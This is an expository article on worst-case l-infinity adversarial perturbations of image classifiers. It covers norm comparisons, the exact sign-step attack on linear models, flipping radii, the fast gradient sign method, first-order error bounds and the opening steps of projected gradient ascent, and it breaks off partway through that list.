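# Worst-case l-infinity perturbations: how they are characterised, how their effect on network outputs is measured, and how they scale with dimension

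## What is a worst-case l-infinity perturbation?

An l-infinity perturbation is a change to the input of a machine-learning model in which no number moves by more than a fixed amount. In a photograph, it may change every colour value, but only slightly. The worst-case perturbation is the permitted change that harms the model's output most. Interest in the subject grew after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that alterations too small to see could make accurate image classifiers give wrong answers. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Much of the theory since then concerns how the size of the smallest harmful change depends on the input dimension d, the number of coordinates in the input.

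The running example is CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that inputs lie between 0 and 1. The usual limit on the perturbation, called its budget ε, is 8/255, or about 0.031, so each colour value can rise or fall by at most 8 on the original 0–255 scale.

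A neural network classifies an input x by computing scores. With two classes, it computes one score, whose sign determines the class, and with ten classes it computes ten scores and picks the class with the largest. The margin is the amount by which the scores favour the correct class. For two classes, this is the score itself, with its sign flipped if the correct class is the negative one. For ten, it is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The classification is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. Training minimises a loss, a smooth penalty that falls as the margin grows. For two classes, a common choice is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin.

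### The inner problem

Write δ for the perturbation, a list of d changes. Its l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value among them. The points x + δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε fill a cube centred on x with sides of length 2ε. In two dimensions this is a square; for a CIFAR-10 image it is a cube with 2^3072 corners. Finding the worst case means solving

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

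where L is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights and y is the correct label. This is the inner problem. The name comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who placed it inside the training of the network:

minimise over θ the average, over inputs and labels, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is an attack on the network, and the outer minimisation is a search for weights whose loss stays low even under the best attack. Solving the pair approximately is called adversarial training. If the resulting loss is close to zero, no perturbation in the cube can fool the network on typical data, including perturbations from attack methods not yet invented.

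"Worst case" means that the maximum sits inside the formula, so the attacker picks δ after seeing the weights, the input and the label, and may pick a different δ for every image. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, described this as a question of who moves first. The defender usually wins if the attacker commits first, because the defender can then train on the attacks, but defence becomes very hard when the defender commits first and the attacker can adapt. Knowing the weights makes a large difference in practice. When Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at the 8/255 budget, a seven-step attack computed from the network's own gradients cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%, while the same attack computed on an independently trained copy reduced it only to 64.2%.

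Random noise of the same size usually changes the score far less. Its expected inner product with any fixed direction is zero, so the effects of its coordinates on the score tend to cancel, whereas every coordinate of a worst-case perturbation pushes the score the same way. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) compared training on the two kinds of perturbation using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of ε = 0.25. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training on random noise of plus or minus ε in each pixel reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

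### Four measures of the damage

The literature measures the effect of a perturbation in four ways, and results that look contradictory sometimes just use different ones.

The most direct measure is the change in score, which is how far the margin can fall within the budget. A second measure is the increase in loss, which the inner problem maximises. Robust error is the probability, over inputs drawn from the data, that some perturbation within the budget makes the classifier wrong. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that it can never be lower than the ordinary error, since the budget always allows leaving the input unchanged. The flipping radius, which Zhao calls the local robust radius, is the smallest budget at which some perturbation changes the predicted class of a given input.

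These quantities are related through the margin. For an input that the network classifies correctly with margin m, the worst-case fall in the margin grows with the budget, and the flipping radius is the budget at which that fall reaches m. Robust error at budget ε is the ordinary error plus the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but whose flipping radius is at most ε. A curve of robust error against budget therefore starts at the ordinary error and rises with the cumulative distribution of flipping radii.

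The loss can rise sharply without changing the predicted class. If an input has margin 4 and the worst perturbation lowers it to 1, the loss log(1 + e^(−m)) rises from 0.018 to 0.313, about seventeenfold, but the prediction stays the same. If the network's score is then multiplied by ten, every decision, the robust error and the flipping radius are unchanged, but the margin falls by 30 instead of 3, from 40 to 10, and the loss after the attack is only 0.00005. Because score and loss both depend on the scale of the output, a theorem about either cannot establish misclassification unless the change is compared with the margin.

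In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) distinguish "adversarial damage", the average rise in loss, from "adversarial vulnerability", the probability that some perturbation changes the predicted class. Vulnerability is at least as large as the drop in accuracy, because it also counts changes from one wrong class to another. In their training runs, loss and classification error moved in opposite directions even without an attack. From about the 40th pass through the data, the loss on test images rose while the error on the same images kept falling.

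With two classes, the perturbation that maximises the loss also minimises the margin, because the loss decreases as the margin increases. The usual loss for ten classes depends on all ten scores, so the perturbation that maximises it may not minimise the margin.

### Cubes, balls and the factor √d

Two other norms appear constantly alongside l-infinity. The l2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length, and the l1 norm ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. The set of perturbations with l2 norm at most ε is a round ball. The l1 version is a diamond with its points on the coordinate axes. For any δ with d coordinates,

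‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂

and hence ‖δ‖₁ ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞. The left-hand inequalities become equalities when only one coordinate changes, which is the extreme case of a sparse perturbation. The right-hand ones become equalities when every coordinate changes by the same amount, the extreme dense case. A perturbation that uses its full budget everywhere therefore has l2 length ε√d and l1 length εd. For a CIFAR-10 image:

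| Perturbation | l-infinity norm | l2 norm | l1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| One colour value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Every value moves equally, total l2 length 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| One colour value moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 0.5 in the lower rows is the usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, lists separate tracks for the two norms. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, because the corners of the l-infinity cube lie about 3.5 times as far from the image as the l2 budget allows, while a single colour value can move sixteen times as far under the l2 budget as it can within the cube.

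The gap between the norms widens with resolution. An image of 64 by 64 pixels has four times as many coordinates as one of 32 by 32, so the same 8/255 per coordinate gives an l2 length of 3.48 instead of 1.74. A fixed l-infinity budget therefore allows a larger l2 length as d grows, which explains part of the apparent increase in fragility in high dimension.

### How long is an input?

Whether that extra length helps the attacker depends on how the length of the input scales with d. In one common convention, the coordinates are of order one, as pixel values are. The input then has length about √d, the full-budget perturbation has length ε√d, and the ratio of perturbation to input is about ε at every resolution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use this constant signal-to-noise ratio to justify holding the l-infinity budget fixed as d changes. To compare across norms, they scale the l2 budget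 as ε√d and the budget for a general lp norm as ε · d^(1/p).

In much of the theory, every input instead has unit length. A typical coordinate is then about 1/√d, and the budget must shrink in proportion to the coordinates to represent the same visible change. If the root-mean-square colour value of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.5, the image has length 27.7, and rescaling it to unit length turns a budget of 8/255 into about 0.0011.

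A theorem that gives a flipping radius of 1/√d for inputs with coordinates of order one gives a radius of 1/d when the same inputs are rescaled to unit length. For unit-length inputs, a flipping radius of order 1/√d does not indicate fragility, because the perturbation has to be as large as the coordinates it changes.

Experimental papers also express the budget in different units, which can make equal budgets look different. Mądry and colleagues write the CIFAR-10 budget as 8, on the original 0 to 255 pixel scale. Others divide the pixel values by their standard deviation, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give as about 0.2 on a 0 to 1 scale, and in those units the same budget is about 0.157.

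### Why this norm, and what it misses

The original argument for l-infinity was based on image precision. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a sensible classifier should not react when every coordinate changes by less than that. This is a good argument for a budget of about 1/255, but it does not justify a budget of 8/255.

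Goodfellow later gave a different defence, which does cover larger budgets. Testing a classifier on altered images requires knowing their correct labels. Asking people for labels is slow, so researchers reuse the label of the nearby original. On this view, the budget should be as large as possible without changing the true class, even if people can see the change. He favoured l-infinity over l2 because it prevents the attacker from concentrating the whole change in a few pixels and redrawing the digit. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a handwritten 4 legible, yet its l2 length is 4.8, more than the 2.83 between the closest 4 and 9 he found. In l-infinity the noise measures at most 0.3, less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of digits from different classes.

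The l-infinity norm is also mathematically convenient. The cube is a product of d separate intervals, so changing one coordinate doesn't limit how much the attacker can change the others. For a linear score, the inner problem splits into d one-variable problems and has an exact solution. I suspect this convenience explains much of the norm's popularity.

The cube is a poor model of what people notice, because it leaves out some harmless changes and can include changes that matter. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that for most images it is a large change in any lp norm. At the other extreme, Mądry and colleagues mention that a budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image uniform grey.

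Budgets well below 0.76, the distance between real digits, can still change the true class, so that distance overstates the safe range. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, edited MNIST digits by hand to look like other digits while staying inside the cube, then asked people to label the results. The edits changed the human label in 26% of cases at a budget of 0.3 and in 88% at 0.4. They then tested a network that had certificates for 87% of test images at 0.4. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. The network agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made edits. The proofs were correct, but the network kept its original prediction on images that had become different digits.

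The running budget is much milder, though the change is sometimes visible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured attacks at 8/255 with LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal activations that tracks human judgements of similarity fairly well. The average was 0.067, close to the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and the change was perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images. Attacks of this size probably change the correct label of some images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 73.71% accuracy under attack, and people also failed on much of the altered data that it got wrong. The best model in *VanillaBench* reaches 75.28%, and some of its remaining errors under attack may likewise be on images that no longer have a clear right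 answer.

Resistance to l-infinity changes also does not make a network categorise images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four classifiers matched people about half the time on average, but the design guarantees this because each choice matches exactly one classifier in the pair. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

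A better distance is hard to construct. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that always ranks same-class images as closer than different-class images is as hard as solving the classification task. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) takes a more practical approach and bounds LPIPS instead of a norm. The attacker's limits then depend on a second neural network, and the constraint loses the coordinate-by-coordinate structure that makes the cube tractable.

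## Which perturbation is worst for a linear classifier?

A linear classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Many also add a constant b, in which case w·x + b replaces w·x throughout. The inner problem can be solved exactly for this model, and most of the theory for neural networks starts from that solution.

Write the correct label y as +1 or −1, so that the margin is y w·x. A perturbation δ changes the margin to

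y w·(x + δ) = y w·x + y w₁δ₁ + … + y w_d δ_d.

The attacker wants the added terms to be as negative as possible. The budget only requires each δᵢ to lie between −ε and ε, so the attacker can minimise the terms one at a time. The lowest possible value of y wᵢδᵢ is −ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker gets by moving coordinate i the full distance ε against the sign of y wᵢ. Over all coordinates this gives

worst perturbation: δ = −ε y sign(w)

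worst-case margin: y w·x − ε‖w‖₁.

The worst-case perturbation is a sign step, which moves every coordinate by the same amount, however small its weight. The size of the weight affects only how much that move changes the classifier's output.

The l1 norm appears because it is the dual of the l-infinity norm. The dual norm of w is the largest inner product of w with any vector of norm at most one, which for l-infinity is the sum of the absolute weights, as derived above. The l2 norm is its own dual, so the worst perturbation with l2 norm at most ε is parallel to w and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. If the l1 norm is bounded by ε instead, the worst perturbation changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖∞.

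### The flipping radius

The predicted class changes once the worst-case fall exceeds the size of the score. The flipping radius is therefore

|w·x| / ‖w‖₁.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, prove this geometrically by growing a cube around x until it touches the plane where the score is zero. The points of contact always include a corner of the cube, and the sign step leads to that corner. The formula for general norms, with the dual norm in the denominator, is older than the study of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits it to a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis.

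For w = (2, −1, 0.5, 0) and x = (1, 1, 1, 3), the score is 2 − 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. Since ‖w‖₁ is 3.5, the flipping radius, which is the budget at which the score can reach zero, is 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. If the correct label is +1 and the budget is 0.1, the attacker lowers the first and third coordinates by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The score falls by 0.35 to 1.15, so the class stays the same. The fourth coordinate is the largest in the input, but changing it doesn't affect the score because its weight is zero.

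The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary depends on the norm that measures it:

| Norm | Smallest perturbation | Size in that norm |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (−0.43, 0.43, −0.43, 0) | 0.43 |
| l2 | (−0.57, 0.29, −0.14, 0) | 0.65 |
| l1 | (−0.75, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 |

### Ties, other losses and more classes

The worst perturbation in the example is not unique, because the fourth weight is zero and the attacker can change that coordinate by any amount between −ε and ε without affecting the score. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) covers such cases with one formula for any norm. For l-infinity, the formula replaces sign(w) with any vector whose i-th entry is sign(wᵢ) if wᵢ is non-zero and any value between −1 and 1 if wᵢ is zero.

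With two classes, the sign step also maximises any loss that decreases as the margin grows, and the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss evaluated at the margin y w·x − ε‖w‖₁. Some losses create additional ties for the worst perturbation. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), which support vector machines use, is zero for every margin m above 1. If the margin stays above 1 after the sign step, every perturbation within the budget gives zero loss.

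Regression needs a small change, because a prediction can be wrong in either direction. Suppose that y is now a real-valued target and the loss is (y − w·x)². Within the budget, the prediction can take any value from w·x − ε‖w‖₁ to w·x + ε‖w‖₁. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so the attacker only has to compare two sign steps, and the better one pushes the prediction further from the target. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the resulting maximum as

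(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)².

With a target of 2 in the worked example, the worst perturbation within a budget of 0.1 raises the error from 0.5 to 0.85 and the squared loss from 0.25 to about 0.72. If the target is exactly 1.5, the two sign steps increase the loss equally. Minimising this worst-case loss over w also penalises large weights, much as Lasso regression does.

With several classes there is a weight vector for each, and the attacker needs only one rival class to overtake the correct one. If c is the predicted class and j a rival, the gap between their scores is (w_c − w_j)·x, which is itself a linear score with weights w_c − w_j. The two-class result applies to each gap, and Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, obtain the flipping radius by taking the smallest value:

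min over j ≠ c of (w_c − w_j)·x / ‖w_c − w_j‖₁.

The runner-up is not always the easiest rival to reach. Suppose the predicted class has the weights from the example, and its two rivals have weights (1, −1, 0.5, 0) and (−2, 1, 1, 0), with scores of 0.5 and 0. The runner-up trails the predicted class by 1 and differs from it in only one weight, by 1, so the attacker needs a budget of 1 to close the gap. The other rival trails by 1.5, but its absolute weight differences add up to 6.5, so a budget of 1.5/6.5 ≈ 0.23 is enough.

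Each rival class requires its own sign step. As Goodfellow and colleagues noted, a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weight vectors of all the classes at once, so assuming that each class's score can be attacked separately overstates the damage.

### Clipping to the valid range

Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so a black pixel, for example, can't get darker. This limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can still choose each pixel's change independently. The attacker moves each pixel in the same direction as before and stops at ε or at the end of the valid range, whichever comes first. For a linear score and a fixed l-infinity budget, taking the sign step and then clipping the result therefore gives the worst valid perturbation. With an l2 budget, clipping the best unconstrained step generally doesn't, because the attacker could use the length lost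 to clipping to move other pixels further.

Finding the flipping radius takes more than a single division because pixels reach their limits at different budgets. As the budget grows, fewer pixels can still move, so the margin falls more and more slowly. Hein and Andriushchenko handle the range constraint with algorithms whose running time grows as d log d, about the time needed to sort the pixels. If no valid image reaches the boundary, the attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) sets each pixel to 0 or 1 according to the sign of its weight, which gives the valid image closest to the boundary.

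### Worst-case and random noise

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 pixel values, here between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is +1/√d or −1/√d, so that w has an l2 norm of one. Its l1 norm is then √d, about 55.4. At the usual budget of 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, the sign step moves the score by 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74.

If the attack is replaced with independent noise, drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255 in each coordinate, the average shift in the score is zero. The variance of the noise in one coordinate is ε²/3, and the variances of independent terms add, so the standard deviation of the shift is ε‖w‖₂/√3, or about 0.018. This is 96 times smaller than the worst-case shift.

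Part of that factor arises because uniform noise rarely moves a coordinate by the full ε. If every coordinate moves by exactly ε, up or down at random, the standard deviation of the shift is 0.031, still 55 times smaller than the worst case. For such noise to produce even half the worst-case shift, three quarters of the 3,072 signs would have to match the attack's. On average half of them match, with a standard deviation of about 28 coordinates, so three quarters is almost 28 standard deviations above the average.

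Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove a similar result for the l2 norm. They compare the average l2 length, over the data, of the smallest perturbation that changes the class with the average length at which noise in a uniformly random direction changes it with some small probability p. For any linear classifier and any p below 1/12, the random-noise length is between √d / √(2 ln(2/p)) and √d / √(1 − 12p) times the worst-case length. With p = 1% and d = 3,072, it is 17 to 59 times as long. The factor √d appears because a unit vector in a random direction in d dimensions has a component of about 1/√d along the weight vector w.

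Their measurements fall within the predicted range. They trained a linear support vector machine to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, after rescaling every image to unit length. The worst-case perturbation had an average length of 0.04, against 0.94 for random noise, which is nearly the length of the image. For telling handwritten 4s from 5s, the average lengths were 0.08 for the worst-case perturbation and 0.97 for random noise.

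Partial knowledge of the weights helps the attacker a lot. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) lets the attacker choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions and finds that its l2 length must be about √(d/m) times the worst-case length. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the factor is about 10.

### The ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm

The √d gap in l2 is the same for every w because the l2 ball has the same shape in every direction. The l-infinity ball is a cube, so its gap depends on how the classifier's weight is spread over the coordinates. Franceschi and colleagues prove that the budget at which uniform noise flips the class with a small fixed probability is the flipping radius multiplied by a factor of order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂.

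This ratio lies between 1 and √d. It equals √k when k weights have equal size and the rest are zero, so its square works as an effective number of coordinates in use. In the four-coordinate example the ratio is 3.5/2.29, or 1.53, which corresponds to about 2.3 coordinates. If the direction of w is random, Franceschi and colleagues show that the ratio approaches √(2d/π), about 80% of the maximum. For d = 3,072, weights of l2 length one and a budget of 8/255:

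| Weights | ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ | Worst-case shift | Standard deviation under uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-zero weight | 1 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| 100 equal weights, the rest zero | 10 | 0.31 | 0.018 |
| Random direction | 44 | 1.39 | 0.018 |
| All weights equal in size | 55 | 1.74 | 0.018 |

Random noise has the same effect in all four rows, so testing with it can't show which classifier is most vulnerable to worst-case perturbations.

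The result also applies to a neural network whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the input, with w replaced by the gradient of the score at the nearest boundary point. Franceschi and colleagues tested this on VGG-19, an image network, with 200 ImageNet photographs. Their estimate of the network's tolerance to noise closely matched the measured value, even though it assumes a gradient in a random direction and uses a constant fitted on a linear digit classifier. They also found that most images kept their label when stored with only 3 bits per colour value. If the eight levels are evenly spaced, this rounding changes values by up to about 16 on the 0–255 scale, twice the usual adversarial budget.

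The ratio matters beyond the comparison with noise because it converts l2 distances into l-infinity ones. The l2 distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖₂, so

flipping radius = (l2 distance to the boundary) ÷ (‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂).

How the flipping radius scales with d therefore depends on two quantities, the l2 distance and the ratio, which can move in different directions. An artificial task from Fawzi and colleagues shows why the choice of norm matters. Images of one class contain a vertical line and are brighter by a small constant a in every pixel, while images of the other contain a horizontal line and are darker by a. The most robust error-free linear classifier adds up the brightness of the pixels, and the l2 distance from an image to the decision boundary is a√d. If a = 0.1/√d, this distance is 0.1 at every resolution. But because all the weights are equal, the ratio is √d and the l-infinity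 flipping radius is a, which falls from 0.02 at d = 25 to 0.002 at d = 2,500.

### Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear, not because they are too irregular, which was a common guess when such examples first appeared. If the weights have average absolute value m, then ‖w‖₁ = md and the sign step changes the score by εmd. With m and ε fixed, this grows in proportion to d, so input changes that are individually too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score. They reasoned that a linear model needs only enough input dimensions to have adversarial examples, and that modern networks share this weakness because their designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. As evidence, they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its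 error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after a sign step of 0.25.

The growth rate depends on the average weight magnitude m staying fixed as d grows. If w instead keeps an l2 norm of one, m shrinks as 1/√d and the worst-case shift grows only as √d.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) raise a more serious objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They point out that w·x is also a sum of d terms. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as d grows, the score also grows in proportion to d, and the flipping radius stays constant. To test this, they enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies d by 51. A linear classifier had a 2.7% error rate at both sizes. The l2 norm of the perturbation that made it misclassify 99% of the digits grew from 4.6 to 31, but divided by √d, it was 0.16 per pixel at both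 sizes.

Enlarging an image mostly copies existing information, so the new terms in w·x have the same signs as the old ones and the score grows as fast as ‖w‖₁. If the terms have mixed signs, they partly cancel, so the score grows more slowly than ‖w‖₁ and the flipping radius shrinks. The experiment therefore shows only that a large d is not enough by itself to make a classifier fragile.

Tanay and Griffin also construct a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier puts equal weight on every pixel in the right half and none on the noise. Its l1-to-l2 ratio is about 71, close to the maximum of 100, but the l2 distance to the boundary is about 35, so the flipping radius is 0.5. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, and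 then people can't tell the class either.

Fawzi and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are vulnerable to small perturbations because they are too inflexible for the task. They prove that if two classes are equally common and a linear classifier makes no errors, the average l2 distance from the data points to its boundary is at most half the distance between the class averages. In their experiments this limit was 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs, while the nearest image of the opposite class was on average 0.72 and 0.39 away. A more flexible classifier raised the average distance to the boundary from 0.08 to 0.32 on the digits but only from 0.04 to 0.06 on the photographs, so inflexibility is at best a partial explanation.

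The argument for linear models also may not carry over to networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of the linear pieces. The network is therefore not exactly linear along that path, but the argument only needs the slope to change little from one piece to the next, which could still be true. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) cites evidence that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust, which is harder to reconcile with linearity as the main cause.

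## How is the worst perturbation approximated for a neural network?

A neural network's score is not a linear function of its input, so the exact solution for linear classifiers does not apply. The usual approach is to treat the network as linear near the input and use the gradient in place of the weights.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It has d entries, one for each coordinate, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate moves. For a small perturbation,

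L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ.

The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the attacker's best move is again a sign step:

approximate worst perturbation: δ = ε sign(g)

approximate worst-case loss: L(x) + ε‖g‖₁.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is fast because a single backward pass computes all d entries of g.

### How large is the error?

If the loss has continuous second derivatives, Taylor's theorem turns the approximation into an equation:

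L(x + δ) = L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here H is the Hessian, the d by d matrix of second derivatives, at some point on the line from x to x + δ. Since no entry of δ exceeds ε, the absolute value of the last term is at most

(ε²/2) · max ‖H‖∞→1,

where the maximum runs over all points in the cube. The infinity-to-1 norm ‖H‖∞→1 is the largest l1 norm that Hu can have when no entry of u exceeds one in absolute value. The true worst-case loss differs from L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ by at most this bound. The sign step's own loss can fall short of the true maximum by up to twice the bound, because the approximation may overstate the loss at the sign step and understate it at the real worst case.

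The error of the first-order approximation can be large even for a linear classifier, because the loss is a curved function of the margin. For the equal-weight CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier, a sign step at the 8/255 budget lowers the margin m by 1.74. If the margin was 2, the loss log(1 + e^(−m)) rises by 0.44, but the first-order formula predicts only 0.21. The sign step is still the exact worst perturbation, and applying the approximation to the margin instead of the loss would give the exact change in the margin.

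For a neural network, the bound is hard to compute. *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) studies rounding errors in network weights, which lead to the same mathematics, and notes that finding the worst second-order term is NP-hard even for convex functions. *SOAR* (2020) avoids the problem by enclosing the cube in an l2 ball of radius ε√d. This gives a bound of dε²/2 times the largest singular value of H, which is easier to estimate but can be loose. For example, it is d times too large if only one coordinate has curvature.

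Many networks consist of ReLU units, which compute relu(z) = max(z, 0). The score of such a network is linear within each of many regions of input space, and its slope jumps at the boundaries between them. Its Hessian is therefore zero inside every region and undefined on the boundaries. The first-order approximation of the score is not exact when the cube contains a boundary where the slope changes, although putting a zero Hessian into the formula would imply that it is. The formula fails there because Taylor's theorem needs second derivatives along the whole path.

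A bound that works for ReLU networks uses the change in the gradient instead of its derivative. The error is at most ε times the largest l1 distance between g and the gradient at any other point in the cube where the gradient exists. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) uses a bound of this kind to explain that a small gradient at x isn't enough for robustness, because the loss may be flat at x and steep nearby.

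The cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for several classes, adds curvature within each linear region. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) shows that the Hessian of this loss with respect to the scores has a norm of at most ½. If the perturbation stays inside one linear region, the error of the first-order approximation is therefore at most a quarter of the squared l2 length of the change in the scores.

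Researchers can also estimate the error of the first-order approximation directly. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) defines a local linearity measure as the largest gap between the loss and its first-order approximation anywhere in the allowed set, and penalises it during training. This gap can only be estimated because finding it exactly is another maximisation over the cube, about as difficult as the original one. The error probably varies a lot between images, since *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) finds that the size of the Hessian has a long tail on real inputs.

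### A test on CIFAR-10

If the first-order account is right, a network's vulnerability should depend mainly on the l1 norm of its loss gradient, and training on sign steps should have nearly the same effect as penalising that norm. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, prove that training on these one-step attacks is equivalent, up to terms of order ε², to adding ε‖g‖₁ to the ordinary loss.

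Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested both predictions on CIFAR-10. They trained many copies of a network with six convolutional layers, using six methods at a range of strengths. Two methods penalised the l1 or l2 norm of the gradient, two added one-step l-infinity or l2 attacks to the training data, one used seven-step attacks for training, and one penalised differences between the gradients of the class scores. They then attacked every network with an iterative method, with perturbations limited to 0.5% of the pixel range.

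When vulnerability was plotted against the average gradient norm, the results for all training methods fell almost on a single curve. Training with gradient penalties gave nearly the same results as training on the matching one-step attacks at equal strengths. Training on seven-step attacks gave much the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as the one-step methods, which suggests that the extra steps added little to the information already in the gradient.

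This is good evidence for very small perturbations. The budget was about a sixth of the usual 8/255. The error bound grows with ε², so for the same curvature it is about 39 times larger at 8/255. In the linear example above, the first-order formula predicts 88% of the rise in loss at the 0.5% budget but only 47% at 8/255.

### Is the worst perturbation always at a corner?

A sign step ends at a corner of the cube unless some entry of the gradient is zero. For a function that is convex in the input, some corner is a worst case, because every point in the cube is a weighted average of corners and a convex function's value at an average is never above the largest of the values being averaged. This result applies to raising the cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier, or the score of a network with one layer of ReLU units whose output weights are all positive. Lowering that network's score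 may require a point inside the cube.

The sign step can pick the wrong corner even when the function is convex. For example, max(u, −3u) is convex and has slope +1 at u = 0.1. With a budget of 1, the sign step moves to u = 1.1, where the function equals 1.1, while a step the other way, to u = −0.9, gives 2.7. In d dimensions there are 2^d corners, and finding the best one is intractable in the worst case.

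Most neural networks are not convex in their inputs. Three ReLU units are enough to make the tent function

t(u) = relu(u + 1) − 2 relu(u) + relu(u − 1),

which is zero up to u = −1, rises in a straight line to 1 at u = 0, falls back to zero at u = 1 and stays there. Suppose an attacker with a budget of 1 wants to raise t from the input u = −0.2:

| Point | Perturbation | Value of t |
|---|---|---|
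| Original input, u = −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Full sign step, u = 0.8 | +1 | 0.2 |
| Opposite corner, u = −1.2 | −1 | 0 |
| True maximum, u = 0 | +0.2 | 1 |

The slope at the input is +1, so the first-order formula predicts a value of 1.8 after the sign step. But the step passes over the peak and ends at a lower value than at the original input, and the value at the opposite corner is lower still.

A weaker rule holds for every ReLU network. Within one linear region, the cross-entropy loss is convex in the input, which *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) uses for a second-order attack. The region boundaries cut the cube into pieces, and because the loss is convex on each piece, the worst point is always a vertex of one of them. The peak of the tent is such a vertex, but a large network can have far too many vertices to check.

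### Projected gradient ascent

The obvious remedy for overshooting is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues made this the standard attack. It is usually called PGD, for projected gradient descent, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. For the l-infinity cube it works as follows:

1. Choose a starting perturbation δ uniformly at random from the cube.
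2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
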